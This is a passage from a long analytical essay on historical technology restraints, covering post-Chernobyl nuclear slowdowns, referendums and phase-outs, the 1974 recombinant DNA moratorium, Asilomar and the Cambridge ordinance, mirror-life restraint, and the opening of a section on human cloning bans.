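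The democracies also had far more reactors and had been adding them faster. In 1985 they had 294 of the 363 reactors in the data. They averaged almost 20 each, and the other countries fewer than four. Dividing each fall by the average number of reactors per country in 1985 gives a fairer comparison.

| What the statistical model allows for | Fall per democracy per year | As a share of its 1985 reactors | Fall per other country per year | As a share of its 1985 reactors |
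|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between countries | 0.70 | 3.6% | none | none |
| Those, plus national income | 1.19 | 6.1% | 0.28 | 7.6% |
| Those, plus each country's own trend | 1.01 | 5.1% | 0.30 | 8.1% |

In the first row, growth stopped in the democracies but continued as before in the other countries. In the second and third rows, the other countries had the larger proportional fall. Neither comparison is obviously right. Controlling for income makes sense because richer countries can afford more reactors, but the answer then depends on how many reactors a country should have added as it grew richer.

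The timing is a more serious problem. *Nuclear Power Worldwide* (Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues, 2020) dates the decline in new construction to 1975, four years before Three Mile Island and eleven before Chernobyl. Reactors take years to build, so a decision in 1986 not to order one would not have reduced openings until the 1990s. Chernobyl could have reduced openings sooner by delaying plants already under construction. An earlier version of the same research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, does attribute the fall to longer construction delays in democracies.

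Delays can't account for the American numbers, though. US utilities placed their last reactor orders eight years before Chernobyl and opened about twenty reactors in the four years after it. Growth stopped when they had finished the plants already under way. This timeline conflicts with Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), an economist's commentary on the draft, which credits Chernobyl with ending nuclear construction in the United States.

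Democracies also differed widely from one another. France had 43 reactors in 1985 and 58 by the early 2000s, and Japan opened more than twenty between Chernobyl and Fukushima. South Korea and Taiwan count as non-democracies for the whole period because Makarin and colleagues classified countries by their political system in 1985. South Korea held a free presidential election in 1987 and has opened about twenty reactors since, so much of the construction counted under non-democracies took place in a democracy.

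Much of the contrast between democracies and autocracies comes from China, so it is hard to draw a general conclusion about autocracy from it. According to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025), operators worldwide started 104 reactors and closed 101 over two decades. China started 51 and closed none. The rest of the world, democracies and autocracies together, had a net loss of 48.

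### Who made use of the fear

Makarin and colleagues think fossil-fuel interests turned public alarm into policy. In a democracy, a technology's commercial rivals can fund candidates, advertise and lobby, and an accident may make politicians more willing to listen. If so, some of the restraint on nuclear power came from rival industries using public fear to hold back a competitor.

The US analysis compared fossil-fuel companies' donations to members of Congress with the members' votes on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards, members who received more cast fewer pro-nuclear votes and more anti-nuclear ones. The shift was largest on close votes and on 37 bills that directly affected nuclear development.

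The companies' donations also rose relative to those of other firms, by about 40% in the 1986 election cycle, and stayed about 49% higher over the next decade. They returned to normal in the 2000s and jumped again after Fukushima. The estimates for the years after Chernobyl are weak, because they reach only the loosest conventional level of statistical significance and the 1986 cycle began more than a year before the accident.

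Advertising spending did not rise. Makarin and colleagues compared newspapers by how much they had depended on fossil-fuel advertising before the accident. A newspaper with twice the share of such advertising increased its anti-nuclear articles by about 20% more over the following months. Editors may have wanted to please advertisers, but newspapers with many oil and coal advertisements probably also had many readers who worked in those industries, which could explain the same pattern.

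British mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. After Chernobyl, each of these members made about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than other members, when the average for all members was 0.02. They did not talk more about health or clean air in general, and members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, so a sudden concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation. The increase came mainly in 1987, around a general election, two years after the miners lost a long strike against a government that favoured nuclear power.

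Britain's parliament rarely voted on nuclear questions, so speeches there did not decide much. Margaret Thatcher's government approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, in March 1987, less than a year after Chernobyl. The evidence from both countries shows that some opponents of nuclear power had a financial interest in its failure, but it doesn't show how many reactors they stopped.

### Which countries build a first reactor

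In *Democratic quality and nuclear power*, Neumann, Sorge and colleagues (2020) studied 166 countries from 1960 to 2017 and found that less democratic countries were more likely to introduce nuclear power. Sorge and colleagues found a similar pattern among countries planning a first reactor. They argue that a government is more likely to pursue an uneconomic technology if parliament and the public can't debate it critically.

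Sorge and colleagues' own account of the newcomers suggests Russian backing as another explanation. Four countries were building their first plants in 2020: Bangladesh, Belarus, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, was building the plants in three of them. Russia was financing almost the whole Belarusian project and had promised 90% of the cost in Bangladesh, a sum equal to nearly half of that country's foreign debt. A government might accept such terms whether or not it held elections.

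Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, made this objection more systematically. They studied 79 countries from 1950 to 2018, all of which had shown interest in nuclear power and had an electricity grid large enough for a reactor. A country's level of democracy had no statistically significant effect on its odds of connecting a first reactor, and nuclear accidents had only a minor effect. Rapid growth in electricity demand raised the odds more than tenfold, and heavy dependence on imported fuel tripled them. A larger economy and a foreign policy close to that of the United States also raised the odds, while a liberalised electricity market roughly halved them.

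They think Neumann and colleagues mistook two other developments for an effect of dictatorship. The Soviet Union supplied reactors to its Eastern European allies, which were undemocratic but also industrialised and close to a supplier. Then, in the 1980s and 1990s, many countries became democratic when there were few places left that both wanted a first reactor and could build one. By then, almost every rich country with fast-growing demand already had nuclear power, except some fuel exporters.

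I see no sign that statistics alone will settle this dispute. Brutschin and colleagues list earlier studies that disagree about whether democracy speeds up construction, autocracy does, or neither matters. Their own study covers only first reactors, so it is weak evidence about democracies that already had nuclear power and decided to give it up.

### Votes and phase-outs

Several democracies held back nuclear power openly, and in some the public voted on it. Austria had finished a reactor at Zwentendorf when the government asked voters in November 1978 whether to switch it on. They refused by 50.5% to 49.5%, a difference of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Some who voted no were probably voting against the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost. Parliament banned nuclear power stations the next month and wrote the ban into the constitution in 1999.

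Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. All three options on the ballot would eventually have ended nuclear power. Two of them, which together won 58% of the vote, allowed the country to complete a programme of twelve reactors first. The third, which won just under 39%, would have stopped at the six reactors already running and closed them within ten years. Parliament set 2010 as the final date for the phase-out, and Sweden went on to increase its reactors from six to twelve.

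Italy held a referendum with three questions on nuclear power in November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl. On the main question, about 80% voted against the government's power to impose sites on local authorities. None of the three questions was about closing existing plants, but the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power as a whole, and the last plant closed in 1990. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94% voted to strike down a law that would have allowed new plants. Turnout was about 55%, just above the half that Italian law requires.

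In 1990, 54.5% of Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants. On the same day, voters rejected a plan to close the existing ones. When the moratorium ran out, they declined to renew it. In 2017, after Fukushima, 58% approved an energy law that banned new plants.

Germany chose to phase out nuclear power through legislation, without a referendum. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Within days of Fukushima, Merkel ordered the oldest reactors shut down. In June 2011 the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to keep eight of the country's 17 reactors shut and to close the other nine by the end of 2022. After Russia cut gas supplies, the government let the last three run until 15 April 2023.

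These are stronger examples of restraint than the American slowdown because the plants worked or were ready to work, their owners wanted to run them, and fear of accidents was plainly a main cause. An autocracy would not have faced a referendum it could lose. But similar countries with the same freedom made opposite choices, and France and Britain held no national vote on nuclear power.

### What the missing reactors cost

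Coal and gas plants supplied much of the electricity that reactors would have generated, and their smoke shortens lives. Using satellite measurements of haze, Makarin and colleagues found that the air over the nearest city became more than 15% clearer after a nuclear plant opened. They converted this change into a reduction in fine-particle pollution, then into a gain in life expectancy, and multiplied by the population affected. They estimated that about 816,000 years of life were saved per plant.

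They then estimated that 389 plants were missing, based on an average fall of 0.3 reactors per country per year across 34 countries and 38 years. That is more than all the reactors in their data in 1985. Multiplying it by the years of life lost per missing plant gives a loss of about 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

Makarin and colleagues warn against taking this number literally. Their pollution data begin in 2001, and they assume that the unbuilt plants would have been in areas at least as populated as those around existing plants. They also could not put a value on any meltdowns avoided by having fewer reactors.

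I would discount it further for two reasons. The American share is based on the assumption that the United States would have built 173 more reactors without Chernobyl, but its utilities had stopped ordering them long before the accident. The calculation also multiplies the number of missing reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, which may contain several reactors. If plants had two reactors on average, correcting that alone would halve the total. Even a small fraction of 318 million would be a very large loss, but we can't tell how large from this method.

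The German closures allow a better estimate, because the plants existed and the date of the decision is known. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), cited by Makarin and colleagues, found that after Germany closed about half its reactors in 2011, power companies burned more fossil fuel and local air pollution rose. They put the cost to society at three to eight billion euros a year. Closing coal plants first would have avoided much of this, which suggests that the order of the closures did as much harm as the decision to phase out nuclear power.

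Makarin and colleagues also think the slowdown left democracies with more dangerous reactors, because operators kept old ones running instead of building new ones. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors rose by almost four years more in democracies than elsewhere. Makarin and colleagues used past accidents to predict the danger at each age, and the predicted danger rises steeply for old designs. In Benson's American data, however, reports of minor events per reactor fell steeply while the reactors grew older. New designs are probably safer than old ones, but better operation can more than make up for a reactor's age.

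### Pauses under authoritarian rule

On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident, China's State Council also suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of existing ones. Construction that had already begun mostly continued. The council resumed approvals in October 2012, but only for coastal sites, which left several planned inland plants waiting.

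Local protests have had some effect in China too. In 2013 officials in Jiangmen, in the south, cancelled a planned nuclear-fuel factory within days of a street demonstration. In 2016 the city of Lianyungang suspended work on choosing a site for a plant to reprocess used fuel, after residents protested. Chinese officials evidently worry about public fear of radiation even though nobody can vote them out.

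The national pause lasted about nineteen months. Beijing ended it as easily as it had imposed it, and no court or legislature could prolong it. By 2026, China had 64 operable reactors and 37 under construction, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*.

In the Philippines, a dictator and then a democratic government made decisions about the same reactor. Ferdinand Marcos was ruling under martial law when Westinghouse began building the Bataan plant in 1976, near a volcano and in a region prone to earthquakes. After Three Mile Island, Marcos halted the work and appointed a commission, which found serious safety problems. He later let construction resume, and the plant was almost ready when a popular uprising removed him in February 1986. His successor, Corazon Aquino, refused to open it after Chernobyl, partly for safety and partly because allegations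 of bribery had made it a symbol of the old government. The plant had cost more than $2 billion, and Filipinos were still paying off the loans in 2007.

Bataan fits the claim that democracies are more willing to give up a reactor, since Marcos paused the project and Aquino ended it. It also shows that a dictator with no election to fear can respond to a foreign accident.

### How long has the restraint lasted?

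Public opinion can recover from an accident, though it may take many years. In the United States, Gallup found 62% in favour of nuclear energy in 2010 and 44% in 2016. Most of that fall came after 2012, when support was still 57%, so Fukushima was probably not the main cause. By 2025 support had recovered to 61%.

American law has moved the same way. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and cut some of its fees. The votes were 393 to 13 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One set an 18-month limit for deciding on applications for new reactors and gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

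The NRC has since worked faster. It approved a small reactor design by NuScale in May 2025, that summer cleared the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to restart, and in December finished its safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming ahead of schedule. In SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*, the critic Edwin Lyman says the NRC is also considering exempting plants from some off-site emergency planning. He objects to a rule change that would let some companies build reactors without a thick containment structure if they can show on paper that safety won't suffer.

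Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson a few weeks after signing the orders. Lovering, in *When Power Becomes a Liability*, describes doubts about whether the NRC can remain independent. The fear, reflected in the title, is that such political pressure will turn the public against nuclear power again. That fear seems reasonable, because an accident at a hastily licensed plant would discredit the whole reform.

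Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in May 2025, by 102 votes to 8. Three Belgian reactors closed in 2025. Two of them closed after the repeal, which did not keep them open because their owner had spent years preparing to shut them. *Global highlights for 2025*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body, attributes all three closures to political decisions.

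Italy's cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to prepare for new reactors, despite the two referendums. Sweden abandoned its 2010 deadline long before it arrived, and six of its twelve reactors still run.

Taiwan's last reactor stopped in May 2025, days after the opposition majority in parliament changed the law to let reactors run longer. That August, about 74% of voters in a referendum supported restarting it. The measure failed because Taiwanese law also requires yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters, and too few people took part.

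Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and by May 2012 none was running. The government at the time planned to give up nuclear power by the 2030s, but the next one dropped the plan, and the first lasting restart came in 2015. Restarts have been slow because each reactor must meet new safety rules and, in practice, win the consent of local leaders. Judges have also stopped several reactors that had met both conditions. By the end of 2025, utilities had restarted 14. In January 2026, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident, at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

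Energy shortages have led governments to drop limits on nuclear power even where people had most reason to fear it. Ukraine's parliament declared a moratorium on new reactors in 1990, four years after Chernobyl, and lifted it in 1993 when the country was short of power. The recent reversals followed growing concern about climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which made gas expensive in Europe.

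So far these governments have changed laws faster than utilities have started reactors. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) counts ten construction starts in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia, and reports that 94% of the reactors begun over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. In the United States, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Review of nuclear energy*, the additions expected soonest include three closed reactors that their owners are preparing to restart, including the undamaged unit at Three Mile Island.

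Democratic decisions against nuclear power have usually lasted between ten and forty years. Their practical effects can outlast the law, because builders lose their skilled workers and closed plants are expensive to revive. These decisions have been hardest to maintain where reactors were still running, since each closure date forced politicians to give up electricity that people were using. Austria had no running reactors to close, and its ban has held since 1978.

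## What did the recombinant DNA moratorium stop, and why did it end?

Biologists halted some of their work on recombinant DNA about a year after the technique became easy, before it had hurt anyone and before any company sold a product made with it. Most of the restraints on nuclear power, by contrast, took hold when utilities were already running commercial reactors. This moratorium is the best-known case of scientists restraining themselves, and *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (Fountain, 2026) offers it as a model for AI companies.

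### Two kinds of experiment

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer in rodents to DNA from common gut bacteria. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory warned him that bacteria carrying such DNA might escape and colonise people. Grace (2015) reports in the case study *The Asilomar Conference* that the warning annoyed Berg. But he talked to colleagues, found he couldn't argue that the risk was zero, and postponed the next step. Janet Mertz, the graduate student whose thesis depended on it, also gave it up.

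Berg's private decision was soon no longer enough. At a conference in the summer of 1973, Herbert Boyer described a method, developed with Stanley Cohen, that made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. By then other laboratories were requesting materials. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked that some of them planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

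The committee published its answer in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. In what became known as the Berg letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

1. Giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it.
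2. Joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself independently.

They asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" a third type of experiment, putting animal DNA into bacteria, and requested no limits on other work. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

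Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, but Grace concludes that all scientists observed it, even those who thought it foolish. Part of her evidence is an article by Berg and Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise the moratorium and had reason to remember it favourably. Still, there are good reasons to think compliance was high. The field was small, and Boyer and Cohen, who stood to gain most from going ahead, had signed the letter. The committee had also kept its list short, partly so that others would accept it, and had said roughly when the next decision would come.

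### Asilomar

The international meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 to 150 people attended, depending on the source, including 16 journalists according to Cobb (2025) in *Money and murder*. Most of the rest were American scientists. They had four days to decide whether to end the moratorium and, if so, on what terms.

On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if an experiment injured someone. By most accounts the talk frightened the audience into producing recommendations the next day. Agreement was also easier because biologists thought they could breed weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, so an escape would matter much less.

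The organisers had not wanted a vote because they expected it to end the appearance of consensus. The participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly backed the draft. Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the Berg letter, voted against it, as did the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. Watson had decided by then that the fear was misplaced.

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that most of the work should proceed, with safeguards that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk, from minimal to high, with stricter laboratories and weaker bacteria at each step. They wrote that a small class of experiments, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous germs, should not be done with the facilities then available. They admitted that the risk estimates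 would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted safeguards to be strictest at the start and to change as people learned more.

For most of the work, the halt lasted seven months. It ended because the people who had called for it found conditions under which they were willing to continue, though they acknowledged that they did not yet have evidence that the experiments were safe.

### Rules for those who took the money

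The NIH turned the Asilomar advice into detailed guidelines and released them on 23 June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes two containment scales, one for the laboratory and one for the bacteria. The laboratory scale ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, the kind of facility used for the deadliest known diseases. The guidelines were not law, but scientists who broke them could lose NIH funding, a serious threat because the NIH paid for the great majority of this research.

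Private companies had no such grants to lose, but they followed the guidelines anyway, by Grace's account more faithfully than most universities did. Berg thought this was because their plants stood among people's homes, and neighbours who heard of a breach would have picketed them until they closed. In the best-known lapse, in early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientists destroyed the material and repeated the work, and the story came out that autumn.

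The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and tests the NIH commissioned in a high-security laboratory supported this conclusion. Biologists also learned that microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, which made the laboratory versions seem much less strange. Berg later said that after a year or two of oversight most people probably thought the guidelines were unnecessary.

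The weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had believed. The Harvard geneticist George Church told Grace that he and others later tested some of the disabled strains and found that they could live off the contents of ordinary bacteria. The precautions of the 1970s were therefore less effective than they seemed, and the safety record was good mostly because there was no serious danger.

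### Cambridge asks its citizens

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether to let Harvard build a P3 laboratory. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the plan. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of the laboratory. Councillors asked the scientists whether there was zero risk, and the scientists answered with probabilities, which did not reassure the councillors. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that the voluntary moratorium had made things worse, because people took it as an admission that the work was dangerous.

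After a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published by an organisation of radical scientists, reports that the moratorium covered only experiments needing P3 or P4 laboratories, though later accounts often describe it as a halt to all recombinant DNA research in the city. The council extended the moratorium until the following February.

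The city manager, James Sullivan, had to appoint a review board, and he explained his choice in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutrals would spend its time fighting over the neutrals. He also ruled out a board of scientists, since the question had come to the city only because scientists disagreed, and he doubted he could find any without settled views. He instead chose residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital and a former mayor. None had done biological research, but one was a physician certified in infectious diseases, so the board had slightly more expertise than its reputation as a lay body suggests.

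The board worked like a jury, meeting twice a week for about four months and hearing both sides. In December 1976 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reported that two eminent Harvard scientists, one on each side of the dispute, praised the board's work.

The council passed the ordinance on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. Vellucci had fought for a complete ban, but he也 voted yes, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the research. Each institution's safety committee had to include a member of the community with no ties to the institution, and a new city committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories.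 Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and, more seriously for Harvard, closure of the laboratory. The council also banned the most hazardous class of experiments.

Some scientists took their work elsewhere during the dispute. Tom Maniatis, then a young professor at Harvard, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor because of the controversy, according to Gizmodo. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert, which wanted to copy the human insulin gene, flew to a government laboratory in England because the work required a P4 facility and Cambridge, Massachusetts, allowed none. Because of a contamination, they came home with the rat gene instead. Meanwhile, a team working with the California company Genentech had produced human insulin using a chemically made gene, which the strictest rules did not cover.

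### Why Congress passed nothing

In early 1977 a federal law looked likely. The guidelines had an obvious gap for industry, and local governments were starting to write their own rules. That February, *One city's concern* (The Press, 1977) reported that California was drafting a law stricter than any proposed so far. Many scientists were ready to accept a mild federal law if it would protect them from fifty different state laws. *Red Tape and DNA* (The Harvard Crimson) explains that Harvard wanted federal control of the standards because of its friction with the city of Cambridge.

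Supporters of a federal law disagreed about whether it should override local rules in places like Cambridge. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the research but would have let states and cities set stricter rules. Universities wanted Congress to override local rules, and a rival bill in the House of Representatives went further toward doing so than Kennedy's proposal.

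Over the summer the case for any law weakened. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June concluded that the standard laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and Cohen reported evidence that living cells could join DNA from different species without help. Scientific societies made sure Congress heard about both findings. In September Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill. The House bill stalled in committee, and a compromise version failed in 1978.

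Berg told Grace that interest in banning the research cooled because of the prospect of commercial products. That may help explain why legislation failed in 1978. It fits 1977 less well, because Genentech's first human protein became public only in November, two months after Kennedy had given up. New evidence on safety and disagreement over local rules explain more. Opponents of a new law also had an advantage because they could block it at several points in Congress, and without it the research continued under the NIH guidelines.

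Congress passed none of the recombinant DNA bills proposed in the 1970s, but Cambridge did pass a law, and Cambridge Day counts eight other cities and two states that followed. The National Library of Medicine's overview is therefore wrong to say that no state or local proposals became law. Britain brought industry under national rules in 1978, when regulations under its workplace-safety law required every laboratory, public or private, to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work.

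### Conscience or self-interest?

Admirers of Asilomar say the scientists noticed a danger in their own work, stopped, told the public and accepted strict rules. Critics think they acted first to keep Congress out. Grace collected a good deal of evidence for the critics. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, repeatedly warned participants that the government would step in if they did nothing. Singer wrote in 1976, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". Boyer, looking back, thought the attempt at self-regulation was self-serving. The organisers also declined to publish one working group's dissent at length. The historian Sheldon Krimsky suspected they feared that an open split would invite outsiders to take over.

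Avoiding regulation was probably not the scientists' motive from the start. Congress was taking no interest in recombinant DNA when Berg shelved his experiment, or when the 1973 conference wrote to the Academy. Scientists who only wanted to avoid regulation would have done better to keep quiet. Fear of legislation is clear in 1975 and 1976, and it helps explain why the halt ended quickly, with rules that scientists had written and could revise. Yi (2025), a historian of science, finds that by the late 1970s complaints about the effects of regulation and patents on scientific competition were overshadowing concern about safety.

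The complaint that the organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people is harder to answer, although one working group did call for a treaty against military uses. Baltimore and Berg told Grace that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They are probably right, but that limit also meant that a group of mostly biologists decided which questions the public would hear about.

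These omissions came up again at the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. In the title of his *Nature* essay, Matthew Cobb, a zoologist and historian of genetics, called money and murder the dark side of the 1975 meeting. The money was in a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, which Stanford and the University of California had applied for in November 1974, during the moratorium. The murder concerned the Soviet Union, which was secretly starting to apply the new genetics to weapons while Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting. The participants could hardly have stopped that programme, but they might have warned people to look for one. The anniversary meeting, also held at Asilomar, put biological weapons on its agenda. In his report from that meeting, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) also told readers who use insulin that they should be grateful for genetic engineering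 and for Asilomar.

We don't know whether the same scientists would have kept to the moratorium if the danger had looked worse. Grace doubts it. Some participants held that nobody should ever constrain science, and Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that people who could see the risks in a colleague's experiments tended to think their own were safe. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. MIRI, the AI-safety institute that published Grace's report, said in its announcement, *New report* (2015), that nobody had separately vetted the conclusions.

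### Did the rules bring the companies?

Cambridge now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and some people credit the ordinance. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the strictest biosafety rules in the country unexpectedly created a good environment for business and anchored the industry there. According to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, on the work of the historian Robin Scheffler, the rules helped because laboratories are expensive, long-lived buildings, and lenders and developers wanted some assurance that a frightened council would not close them. Sam Lipson, who now chairs the city's biosafety committee, told Cambridge Day that the oversight was part of the city's appeal to Biogen, one of the first genetic engineering companies.

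Biogen chose Cambridge before the city had rules for commercial production. It announced its plans in the autumn of 1980. That November, the city council revived its review board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The council passed rules for private firms the next year, by 8 votes to 1 (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). The 1977 research ordinance may have reassured Biogen, but so may its founders' local ties, since they included Gilbert, at Harvard, and Phillip Sharp, at MIT.

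Other factors could explain the cluster. The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023) describes a developer who became the largest builder of biotechnology laboratories east of the Mississippi by concentrating on land inside the city. The San Francisco Bay Area, home of Genentech, developed a similarly important industry without a famous ordinance. The safest conclusion is that strict local rules did not drive the industry away, an outcome many of their opponents in 1977 would not have predicted. Showing that the rules contributed to the boom would require comparing the city with similar university towns that had no such rules.

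### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists took the Berg letter's approach to a much more distant danger, mirror life. Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Writing in *Science*, Katarzyna Adamala and her co-authors warned that immune systems and natural predators might not recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. They asked researchers not to try to create such bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. They supported continued work on individual mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs.

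Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself but gave it up, and no laboratory has since announced that it is trying to build one. This is only weak evidence that the restraint is working, because the scientists thought success was at least a decade away anyway. The disagreements so far are about work that is possible now. Some researchers would also restrict the larger molecular parts that a mirror cell would need. Others, including Ting Zhu, whose group in China makes mirror-image enzymes, object that this would sacrifice useful research to avoid a remote danger.

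Unlike the Berg committee, these scientists did not promise a meeting that would soon let everyone resume work. If their advice still holds when someone can build a mirror bacterium and wants to, it will be tested harder than the scientists of 1974 ever were.

### Seven months

People remember the recombinant DNA episode as a single pause, but it consisted of several restraints of very different strength.

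| Restraint | What it covered | Whom it bound | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter, July 1974 | Two types of experiment | Anyone willing to comply | Seven months |
| NIH guidelines, June 1976 | All recombinant DNA research, most of it allowed under conditions | Those the NIH funded | Strict for about two and a half years, then gradually looser |
| Cambridge halt, July 1976 | Experiments needing P3 or P4 laboratories | Harvard and MIT, in practice | Seven months |
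| Cambridge ordinance, February 1977 | All recombinant DNA work in the city, with the most hazardous class banned | Everyone in the city | Still in force, with amendments |

The technology was certainly feasible, and scientists wanted it enough to request materials while Berg's committee was still forming. Concern about harm caused the 1974 halt, not cost or technical failure, so on this point the case is clearer than nuclear power. The halt also held back people who wanted to continue. Watson complained that for a couple of years he had thought about regulations instead of science. By March 1977, the pause had brought Berg threats of regulation and considerable political abuse. When a television interviewer asked him that month whether he regretted speaking out, he replied, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," as Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* records.

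The scientists of 1974 gave up very little. They deferred two types of experiment for seven months, in a field with no products to sell, and most of them expected to resume. The moratorium shows that researchers in many countries can stop together without a law while they work out how to go on safely. It is poor evidence that they would give up something valuable for good. Some work did move from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to Cold Spring Harbor and England, but the worldwide halt of 1974 left researchers few places to go.

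The arguments over Cambridge's recombinant DNA law have ended, but the law is still in force. Under a 1993 provision in the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), the NIH guidelines will remain in effect in Cambridge even if the NIH abolishes them. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits from the city.

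## Did laws stop human reproductive cloning?

Nearly thirty years after scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. By comparison, biologists held back some recombinant DNA experiments for only seven months. Dozens of countries have banned human reproductive cloning, but it is hard to tell whether the bans made a difference, because many passed them before anyone could have cloned a person.

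### One technique with two uses

Scientists clone animals by nuclear transfer. They replace an egg's nucleus, which holds almost all of its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. An electric pulse or a chemical then makes the egg divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. The resulting embryo is in effect a much younger twin of the animal that supplied the body cell.

In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned embryo in a woman's uterus in the hope that she would give birth. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in the laboratory for about a week and then take it apart for its stem cells, which can grow into any tissue. A patient's immune system should accept tissue grown from a clone of the patient's cells. The laboratory work is the same until someone decides what to do with the embryo, and most of the legal trouble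 came from this overlap.

Ian Wilmut's group at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, cloned Dolly the sheep from an udder cell of an adult ewe. She was born in July 1996, and the news broke on 23 February 1997. On 4 March President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off.

Clinton also gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel he had recently appointed, ninety days to advise him. Its members found religious and moral opinion divided on whether cloning a child could ever be right, so they based their recommendation on safety. They proposed a federal ban on attempts to create a child by cloning, which would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it and would be written to avoid obstructing other research. Clinton sent Congress a bill on 9 June (*Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition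 Legislation*, 1997).

### Europe and Britain

The Council of Europe, the continent's human-rights organisation, acted faster than Congress. In January 1998 it opened for signature a protocol banning any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. This was the first binding international ban on cloning people, but it applies only to states that ratify it, and Britain and Germany never did. Each country can also decide what counts as a "human being" under the protocol, which leaves room for research on embryos.

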